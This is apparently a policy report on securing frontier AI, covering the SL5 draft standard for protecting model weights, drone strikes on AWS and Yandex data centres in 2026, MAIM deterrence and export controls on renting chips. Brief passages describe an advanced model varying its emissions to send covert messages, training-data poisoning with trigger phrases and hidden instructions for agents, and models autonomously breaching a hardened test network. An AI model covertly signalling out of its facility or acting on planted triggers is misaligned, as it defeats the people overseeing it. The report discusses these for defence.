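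A bandwidth limit gives research secrets almost no protection, because at 1 megabyte per second, a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method can be sent out in a hundredth of a second. The limit also can't stop someone from walking out with a drive, which is why the draft covers buildings and staff at such length.

### Rooms built for secrets

The draft borrows its facility rules from US intelligence agencies' standards for rooms where people handle secret material. Every room with access to the SL5 network must be completely enclosed, normally without windows. Staff enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. They may not bring in phones or other wireless devices, and at least two fully vetted people must be present.

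Computers also leak information through radio waves, which a well-equipped spy can pick up from outside. The draft therefore requires shielded rooms, plus shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. The draft also raises the possibility that an advanced model could deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send a message. It lists whether racks need the full 100 decibels as an open question.

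These rules are expensive to meet after construction, because a developer can't easily turn a finished data hall into a sealed metal box. They also mainly protect against spying. A building that lets no radio signals out may still be easy to disable by damaging its power supply.

### Accelerators that don't trust their own servers

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but an accelerator has to decrypt them to compute with them. In an ordinary server, the host (the general-purpose computer that gives the accelerators their work) can read the accelerators' memory. An attacker who controls the host can therefore copy the weights.

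Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent the host from accessing the workload. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the chip identifying itself and the software it is running. In the SL5 design, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. As the accelerator starts up, it records a digital fingerprint of the firmware it loads.
2. It signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
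3. The server that holds the decryption keys checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
4. If everything matches, that server sends the key for the weights in a form that only this accelerator can read.
5. The accelerator blocks the host from its memory, decrypts the weights and does the work. It encrypts the results before it lets the host back in.

The draft also wants accelerators to encrypt the data they send one another, since training spreads the weights over thousands of chips.

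Current products fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor could undo the protection. Vendors also generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, but SL5 is meant to protect against attackers such as a spy who has a few hours alone in the building.

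Attestation shows that approved software is running, but approved software can still leak weights. One permitted operation might copy a block of memory, and another might return a block of memory as output. Each is harmless alone, but a hostile host could run one after the other to extract weights. One possible defence is Ascend-CC, a research design in which the chip's firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved order. Another is to merge many small operations into one larger program and check it as a whole. Nobody yet knows whether either would be practical for the full range of researchers' work.

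RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. It still needed work two years later, when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*. The leaders ranked confidential computing fourth in importance for AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. RAND had recommended developing a similar device that could run a model through a narrow interface without revealing its weights. It would be particularly valuable for public services, which cannot disconnect from the internet.

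Hardware security features take years to develop, so a developer that wants SL5 accelerators in 2029 has to persuade its chip supplier now.

### Staff and suppliers

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All applicants fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. The company repeats its checks every 13 to 18 months, most often for the custodians who can handle the weights.

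Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian. The benefit depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of secretly working for a spy agency.

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy | Chance of at least two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
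| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A two-person rule cuts the risk more than twentyfold when 10 people have access to the weights, but it hardly helps when 1,000 do, unless the company also controls who can approve whose requests. This supports the RAND experts who wanted to limit access to the low tens of people. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests avoiding part of this dispute by letting most researchers use the weights through restricted software that never reveals them.

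A company vetting its own staff can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees. The draft has no settled standard for screening people who aren't US citizens, which is a large gap because the field recruits worldwide. According to the draft, adequate vetting may require government help, possibly including new legal powers.

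Attackers can also get in through suppliers. The draft requires developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors and inspect important parts. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the buyer would test a sample to confirm that the host cannot read the accelerators' memory and that the accelerators reject unsigned firmware. The draft also recommends buying from several suppliers where possible, but this is often not possible for leading accelerators, most of which come from TSMC.

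Training data is also a supply that attackers can tamper with. They could plant text on a website that teaches a model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase, or hide instructions in code that an AI agent will later read. The draft requires outside data to stay in a physically separate holding area until automatic filters have checked it, and people review what the filters flag. The draft acknowledges that today's filters are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. It asks developers to fund better ones but leaves open whether good enough filters are possible. Of the draft's requirements, adequate filtering looks the least likely to be ready by 2029.

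### Where security stands

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of an AI company's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Two leading models had leaked, one from Meta in 2023 and arguably one from Mistral in 2024, but in both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe, because copying them doesn't disrupt the original model. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of top state operations.

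Some developers have publicly committed to defences that would stop criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Even SL3 is two levels below what RAND thinks is necessary against a determined leading state.

Meanwhile, hacking has become much easier. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as well defended, with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The network's builders had spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

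*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes a test in which AI models tried to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. The models started with a computer connected to the network and no login details. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

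GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run cost about $50.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No human defenders were watching, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that many real networks may be less secure than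 the simulated one.

The result makes part of RAND's scale look out of date. In 2024, RAND sorted attackers by money, skill and staff. If $168 can now buy work that used to need a skilled team, a criminal group may be able to carry out software attacks that RAND expected only from states. Bribing a custodian or getting into a guarded building is no easier than before, so a developer at SL3 should worry first about its software defences. Isolation and bandwidth limits become more attractive because they still give some protection after an attacker finds a software flaw.

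The models were also tested with their safeguards against helping with hacking turned off. The public versions have these safeguards on, but someone who stole the weights could remove them. One theft could therefore give the thief a better tool for stealing other models' weights.

### Who should pay, and who should insist

A developer that pays for security protects other people as well as itself, which gives it too little reason to spend. Suppose a programme would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, the programme is worth 0.08 × $5 billion, or $400 million a year, to the company. If the thief would also do $20 billion of harm to everyone else, it is worth $2 billion a year to society. A programme that costs $1 billion would then be well worth having, but the developer would be better off without it. (All these figures are invented.)

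Voluntary standards are the quickest to write and the easiest to change. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the SL5 draft, and a company can try out parts of it without waiting for legislation. But a voluntary standard does nothing about the missing $600 million in this example, and a developer that accepts slower research may fall behind one that doesn't. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though it questions whether that gives meaningful assurance.

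Permits are a good way to make sure the building is physically secure. A government could refuse permission for a very large cluster unless the plans include shielding and controlled entrances, which are still fairly cheap to add at that stage. But a permit is mostly a one-time check, whereas software and staff change every month. Planning officials are also unlikely to know much about either.

Government contracts can go further because they bring money and access to resources that companies cannot get on their own. In the United States, contractors can buy encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency and may be able to use the government's trusted chip suppliers. A classified contract could also give companies access to official vetting. However, contracts bind only the companies that choose to sign them. Experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked public-private partnerships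 sixth in importance, partly because some defences cost more than any company could justify commercially.

Only a law can bind a developer that wants neither advice nor public money. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher penalties for those that don't, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Reporting an attack can help other developers look for the same intruder, but it can't recover stolen weights. A law that prescribed particular defences would become outdated, as AISI's overtaken prediction suggests. A better law would specify the kind of attacker a developer must be able to stop and require outside experts to test whether it can.

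Gekker and colleagues also recommend outside audits, though three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells them, as the paper discloses. Many of the same people helped to produce RAND's scale, the SL5 draft and the list of priorities, so agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

The audit recommendation still seems right. SL3 is a reasonable legal minimum for any cluster that holds frontier weights, because its measures exist and some developers have already promised them. It is too early to require SL5, which depends on accelerators and data filters that nobody can buy yet. Meanwhile, governments could require new research clusters to have suitable buildings, and could help pay for the vetting and chip features that every developer would need.

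A future SL5 law would also have to specify which models it covers. If developers made that choice, as they do in the draft, a company could avoid the cost by deciding that its newest model was not capable enough to need protecting.

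## Physical attack and power loss at data centres

Locked rooms and isolated networks protect model weights from thieves, but they do little against a drone or a power cut. In 2026, Amazon and the Russian technology company Yandex each lost several data centres to air attacks. The attacks harmed ordinary cloud services, which rent out storage and computing, much more than AI.

### Amazon in the Gulf

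On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Around 60 AWS services failed, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters cut off both the mains supply and the backup generators at one site.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. The zones in a region all lie within 100 km of one another (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*), which lets data pass between them very quickly. The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones, so the standard backup plans failed.

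Customers lost rented computers, file storage and databases. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank among the companies with serious outages, along with two payment firms and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app. The link to the banks is less certain, because The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* said at the time that it was unclear whether the damage at AWS had caused their problems.

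Companies that could move recovered within days. Careem and several others came back by switching to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia, according to the business news site EnterpriseAM. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down at that point. EnterpriseAM itself also had to move, and it had to restore missing data from its own office. Data-residency rules barred some banks, hospitals and government agencies from moving their data out of the country.

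The buildings took far longer to restore. On 3 March, AWS estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day. By 30 April, its estimate was several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second Bahrain zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

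### Yandex in October

Yandex runs Russia's dominant search engine, a taxi app, a payment service and a large cloud business. It has confirmed attacks on three of its five large data centres.

The first attack, on 8 October, caused a fire at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and Yandex suspended work at a site with tens of thousands of servers. The next day, drones completely disabled several modules at Kaluga, which Yandex once called its most powerful data centre, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. On 11 October, Yandex shut down its entire Vladimir site. It told cloud customers that its remaining capacity was unstable and advised them to use any other recovery plan they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026).

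People in five countries had trouble ordering taxis. Yandex's payment service failed in shops, and the disruption spread to the Russian Railways website, banking apps and supermarket chains. Yandex later described a workaround in which taxi drivers took orders by phone and received the address by text message.

Yandex restored key cloud services on 23 October and ended its emergency terms on 19 November, according to Kommersant, a Russian business newspaper. It never recovered 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, but customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. By 30 November, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the data in its consumer file service, which keeps copies at different sites, and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost, Vedomosti reports.

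Yandex recovered faster than AWS partly because it had bought spare equipment in advance and opened a replacement zone in 13 days, a job it says usually takes months. Another likely reason is that AWS could send its customers to other countries, so it had less need to rebuild quickly where the war was still going on.

### How much of the harm was to AI

The documented losses in the Gulf were of storage, databases and general computing. Any AI product that relied on these services would have failed too, but AWS has not reported losing a training cluster or a model.

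In Russia, the attack on Vladimir disrupted Yandex's speech and image recognition and the interface through which other companies use its language model, YandexGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*.

Reports conflict about Yandex's ability to train models. Two of its three supercomputers were at Sasovo and the third was at Vladimir. The news outlet T-Invariant reported that all three might be out of service, and UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* relayed the claim. T-Invariant later added that soot had entered the machines through a cooling system that draws in outside air, and that cleaning them could take six months. These reports are unconfirmed, and Yandex contradicted them in late October, saying that all three machines were undamaged and that it was setting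 them up at new sites. Yandex has an interest in saying so, and it gave no date for restarting them.

Losing the supercomputers would have hurt Yandex, because sanctions make their Nvidia A100 accelerators very hard to replace. But the machines date from 2021, and the fastest has fallen from 19th to 101st in the world ranking, according to CNews, a Russian technology site. Users would have noticed slower improvement in YandexGPT over months or years, whereas the loss of ordinary servers stopped them from paying for groceries that week.

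The two kinds of harm partly overlap. Valery Stromov, who runs Yandex's voice assistant, told Forbes that some of the company's servers answer requests by day and train models at night.

### Why the backups failed together

Cloud companies design availability zones for accidents, which mostly happen independently. If each of three zones is down 0.1% of the time, any given pair is down together 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time. There are three pairs, so at least two zones are down about three millionths of the time, or roughly 95 seconds a year.

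In a deliberate attack, zone failures are no longer independent, because someone who can hit one zone will probably try to hit the next. If there were a 1% chance each year (an invented figure) of an attack that disabled two zones for six months, the expected share of time with two zones down would be 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. That is nearly 1,700 times the figure for independent failures, and making each zone more reliable in normal use would barely reduce it.

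Distance alone is not enough either. Drones reached all three of Yandex's sites in four days, even though the sites are roughly 200 to 370 km apart, much farther than AWS's zones.

The surviving sites also need spare capacity to take over the lost sites' work. If a company has n equal sites and wants to carry on normally after losing k of them, it can't use more than (n − k) / n of its total capacity before the loss.

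| Equal sites | Highest normal use to survive losing one | Losing two | Losing three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | Not possible |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Yandex lost two large sites and part of a third. It would have had to leave 60% of its capacity idle to keep running after the complete loss of three sites of equal size. By contrast, VK, a Russian social media company, said its services kept running normally after a drone hit just one of its data centres on 18 October.

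Idle capacity is especially expensive for AI. At roughly $40,000 per accelerator, duplicating a 100,000-accelerator cluster would cost $4 billion in chips alone. Research clusters rarely need a duplicate. If the developer saves training progress every hour and keeps a copy elsewhere, an attack destroys at most an hour of training, although the developer must then find other accelerators to continue. A service with millions of users has a much better reason to pay for spare capacity.

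### Power and cables

Most data centres take electricity from the grid through a few large transformers, which lower the voltage to a usable level. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and in the mid-2020s delivery commonly took two to four years. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took almost a month.

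When the grid fails, batteries typically power a data centre for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators can then run as long as fuel keeps arriving. Some AI clusters lack this backup. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Fairwater site in Atlanta had no on-site generators or backup batteries for its GPUs, because the local grid was reliable enough. This is a reasonable saving for training, which can pause, as long as no essential service is later moved to the site.

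The grid can also recover much sooner than a data centre. The drones that hit Vladimir damaged substations too. By the same Sunday morning, crews had restored about 80% of the electricity in the affected districts, according to the regional governor, but the data centre stayed shut.

Data centres can also endanger the grid. On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester on a power line in northern Virginia caused six short voltage dips in less than 90 seconds. Backup systems in many data centres count such dips and, after three in a minute, switch the building to its own power until someone switches it back by hand. About 60 data centres switched at nearly the same moment, removing around 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

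Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. Switching to batteries was sensible for each building, but all of them switching at once removed so much demand that voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down. They did so without serious trouble, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. A much larger drop in demand could trip power stations and start a blackout.

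An attacker might cause the same problem on purpose. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that hackers who controlled how a data centre schedules its work could make its demand jump or fall by more than 100 MW. They would probably need to do this at several sites at once to threaten a large grid, since the Virginia event was 15 times that size.

Grid rules for large data centres have started to change. NERC found in September 2025 that the industry's models and procedures for these sites were inadequate. Months later, more data centres unexpectedly disconnected from the eastern and Texas grids, which led to changes in how grid companies model, monitor and commission these loads. Texas had already passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. With some exceptions, it requires new sites of 75 MW or more that connect from 2026 to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect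 them in an emergency.

Texas's Senate Bill 6 deals with power shortages, so it would not have prevented the Virginia event, in which data centres disconnected from the grid on their own. Preventing such an event calls for a "ride-through" requirement, under which large loads must stay connected during brief voltage dips and return gradually if they do disconnect. Senate Bill 6 also assumes that the state can do without a large data centre for a few hours, which is usually true for a training cluster but may not be for one that runs a hospital's software.

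A data centre that has power but no network connection can't serve anyone outside it. Networks meet at a small number of hubs, so damage to one hub can affect many companies. Russian strikes in Kyiv in September 2026 hit an office of the mobile operator Kyivstar and a telecommunications centre, and several Ukrainian internet and hosting providers then had problems, according to CNews. Another attack briefly left 100,000 households without internet.

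Undersea cables have more alternatives. After cables in the Red Sea broke in September 2025, Microsoft's cloud services kept working, but the company warned customers of delays because traffic had to take longer routes. Training at a single site is the least exposed to cable damage because nearly all of its traffic stays inside the building.

### Which defences are worth buying

Backup copies in another region are the cheapest protection and have the best record in both cases. They preserve data but do not replace lost computing capacity, which is scarce in Russia. Nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity is already in use, according to industry sources in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Some companies are therefore looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

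Russia has also ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state. Owners can use it until the government calls for it, and then have 24 hours to hand it over. Since there is little idle capacity, using the reserve would largely mean displacing other customers.

Spare equipment is the next best purchase. Yandex could hardly have opened a zone in 13 days if it had needed to order the servers first. Transformers are also good spares because they take a long time to replace and, unlike accelerators, do not become obsolete in a few years.

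Data centres are difficult to harden against military attack. AWS's guards, fences and cameras are there to stop intruders, not missiles. Notizie.it's *Yandex sposta supercomputer intatti in siti più sicuri* reports that Russia's digital ministry has recommended blast screens, counter-drone systems and underground halls for the most critical equipment. Ukraine says it is moving digital infrastructure underground. But nearly all the electricity a data centre uses, up to 49 MW at the Kaluga site, turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat needs access to outside air or water. An attacker who can't reach the servers can still target the cooling or the substation. Screens around those parts, and filters or shutters to keep smoke out, would probably provide more protection per dollar than burying the whole site.

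Air defence can reduce the number of hits but rarely prevents all of them. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 479 drones on the night of the Vladimir attack. If 20 drones are heading for one building and defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Interceptors are also scarce in wartime, and defenders have to divide them among data centres, power stations and cities.

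In late August 2026, President Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it, including against drones. The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* reports that data-centre operators were preparing to spend more on physical defences as requirements tightened. The threat of a takeover probably gives owners a reason to protect their sites, but drones reached Sasovo more than a month after the decree was signed, and changing a site's management does not give it more interceptors. A clear standard with fines would give owners much the same incentive without putting officials in charge of systems they may not know how to run.

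### Who should pay

Prokopenko's *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab* (2026) describes how Russian businesses had been bearing the cost of Ukrainian drone attacks for some time before October. On 10 October, between the second and third strikes, Yandex limited what it might owe its customers by adding drone and missile attacks to the events that can excuse it from its contracts, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Third Yandex data center in Russia shut down following reported drone attack*. It did not charge for its cloud platform in October. AWS had given affected customers $150 million in credits by the end of April, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026). Neither the free month nor the credits compensate customers for lost sales, and ordinary business insurance usually excludes war.

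A sensible split of responsibility would depend on who can prevent the loss. Customers can choose to keep a copy in another region, although many won't unless the provider makes it the default, as Yandex now does for backups of new virtual machines. Providers should pay for spare parts, fire protection and screens, since they choose the site and design the building. Governments should pay for air defence, because it protects everyone nearby and private companies mostly can't lawfully operate it. They should also change data residency laws that forbid a foreign backup, or pay for a second domestic site.

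Basic protection costs little by the industry's standards. The American Security Project estimates that US AI data centres need at least $2 billion of extra cyber and physical defences by 2030. That is about 0.4% of the $500 billion or more that it says has already gone into building new centres. So there is little case for a subsidy. Spare computing capacity costs far more, and governments that want it for public services should expect to pay for it.

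### Could exposed clusters deter a race?

Some strategists think it may be useful for the largest clusters to remain vulnerable to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, set out a theory they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

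Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, its rivals would try to stop it. The state that got it first might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, and rivals would find both outcomes intolerable. Rivals could begin with spying, go on to covert hacking that ruins training runs, and finally attack power plants or the data centres themselves. A government that expects this has little reason to make an all-out bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say great powers are already in roughly this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear and building large clusters away from cities.

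The strikes of 2026 support the claim that data centres are easy to hit, but give much weaker support to the claim that exposure acts as a deterrent. Ukraine's president described his country's strikes as a "mirror-like" answer to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Russia did not stop, and on 2 December it said it had hit another one, in Dnipro. The two countries were already at war, so their exchange is a poor test of deterrence in peacetime, but it looks more like escalation than restraint.

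A larger problem is how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let G be what a state gains if it wins the race, C what it loses if a rival wrecks its project, and p the chance that the sabotage fails. Racing is worthwhile if

pG > (1 − p)C.

If winning is worth 100 times the loss from a wrecked project, sabotage would have to succeed about 99% of the time to deter a state from racing. The more winning is worth, the less a rival can rely on the threat of sabotage, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes that winning is worth an enormous amount.

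There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. Yandex says it moved three supercomputers out of damaged sites within about three weeks of the first strike. A developer with copies of its weights and code can resume work on other accelerators, so an attack may only delay it. Jason Ross Arnold has argued that states can't observe a rival's progress well enough to time an attack. Satellite images can show a large building but not an improved training method used inside it. A state could therefore strike too late, or attack a harmless project in a panic. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have warned that the arrangement would be unstable, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could easily start a much larger war.

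Defenders of MAIM can reply that sabotage can be repeated. A state could keep spoiling a rival's training runs through hacking, which is easier to deny than a missile strike, and recent models' success against a well-defended test network makes this more believable. Repeated delays might give governments time to negotiate. This is the best version of the theory, but it only supports the claim that sabotage could slow a rival down. It doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter rivals from trying.

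If MAIM is right, burying a huge research cluster under a mountain could provoke a rival to attack before it is finished, much as building a missile shield can. Strong protection against theft would make the rival more suspicious, because it would also stop the rival's spies from seeing how far the project had got.

Most worthwhile hardening doesn't raise this problem. Smoke filters, spare transformers and anti-drone screens would help protect a cluster against terrorists, criminals and accidents, but not against a great power determined to destroy it. Serving sites need the most protection, because far more people depend on them than on research clusters. Governments therefore have little reason to pay for bunkers for research clusters, even if MAIM is wrong. Buildings that do both jobs, like those housing the Yandex servers that train models at night, are a harder case because a rival could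 not disable the training without also cutting off the public.

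## Who may build, host and rent a large cluster

The owner of a large cluster chooses which country to put it in and which customers can use it. Either choice can undermine an export control on chips, because a company that can't import an accelerator may be able to rent one over the internet.

### Renting what you can't import

Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that gave it access to servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which the United States had barred from export to China. A Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology, arranged the access, according to a March 2024 tender document found by Reuters and described in VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Reuters counted at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Providing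 the access did not break US law, which regulated the shipment of chips but not their remote use.

The university's spending would rent one server with eight H100s for about a month, assuming $5 an hour for each chip. Later deals were far larger. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider.

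The argument Tan relays seems to underestimate INF Tech's 2,300 chips. It holds that they could fine-tune a frontier model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, 2,300 of them would take about 56 days to complete 10²⁵ operations, the amount at which European law begins to treat a model as a frontier system. At the same speed, Tencent's 15,000 chips would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ in under three months.

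China may be renting a total of 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise its supply of AI compute by about 60% in 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS on a bill in Congress. Estimates vary widely, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs customer checks just to find out the true figure.

### The law in December 2026

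The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, long treated cloud computing as a service. In 2009 and 2014 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that data centres opened in countries around China to sell it computing time, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

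Under the regulation of 19 November 2026, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP (the measure of chip speed used in the export rules) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). INF Tech's chips come to roughly seven times the limit and Tencent's to 45 times.

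A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. Holland & Knight explains that work a non-Chinese customer does for a Chinese company, such as training a model, also counts as Chinese. Separate data centres that pool their computing count as one. The one notable exemption is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, and suppliers must still report those.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If an operator starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. American operators are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that were already selling this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim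 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS also says that some of this business was already illegal because, by its reading, chips for a data centre that mainly serves one Chinese company have needed a licence since 2023. In November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 49% Chinese share would be 49,000 chips, about 65 times what the new regulation allows without a licence.

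The regulation may not survive a challenge in court. The 2018 law behind US export controls covers goods, software and technology, and WilmerHale doubts that it lets BIS regulate every part of a computing service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the question. In a December 2025 statement from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025), one of the bill's sponsors said that BIS had no power to require a licence for remote access. A company that sues will probably quote that statement. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate has not passed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists three chip bills as joining the defence bill, and this one isn't among them.

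The regulation also applies only to chips that leave the United States, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent a cluster in Texas. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify customers who train large models, but the proposal had not become law by August 2024. Tan found in May 2026 that Chinese companies could still legally rent clusters in the United States. Tan recommends closing both routes together, since customers shut out of Malaysia would otherwise turn to Texas.

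The Senate version of the bill covers customers who rent bare machines but not those who use a managed service, where the provider also runs the training software. A developer barred from renting bare machines could switch to a managed service, so IAPS recommends covering both. The House version is broad enough to cover finished software, so it might let BIS decide which foreigners can use an American AI model at all. Congress should debate that power separately.

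### Cloud providers as checkpoints

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes that companies renting out very large amounts of computing be required to establish who their customers are, as banks must before moving money. It argues that renting computing gives a government finer control than selling chips. A provider can suspend an account within minutes, but nobody can recall a chip that has already reached China.

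*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan and colleagues, 2024) divides the provider's job into four parts. The provider secures the cluster and the models on it. It keeps records of who rents how much computing power. It verifies what customers say about their work, for example by checking that a training run could not have used more computing than the developer reported. It enforces the rules by refusing customers or cutting them off.

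A rule that covered only companies that rent out clusters would leave out developers that train in their own data centres, as Google and Meta do. Any duty to report large training runs therefore has to apply to companies that own the clusters they use, as well as to those that rent them out.

### What a provider can see

A provider can estimate the size of a job from its billing records. If a customer uses n chips, each with a peak speed of r operations per second, for t seconds, and the chips average a fraction u of their peak, then the total is

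C = n × r × t × u.

A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, or about 2 × 10²⁵ at 40% of full speed. The provider can therefore tell, without opening the customer's files, that the job stayed below 10²⁶ operations and probably passed 10²⁵.

Power and network readings help show whether a customer is training a model or serving one. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, with heavy, regular traffic between them and little to the outside world. Serving rises and falls with users' waking hours and sends a steady stream of answers to the outside world. These signals remain visible even if the customer uses confidential computing to hide the data being processed.

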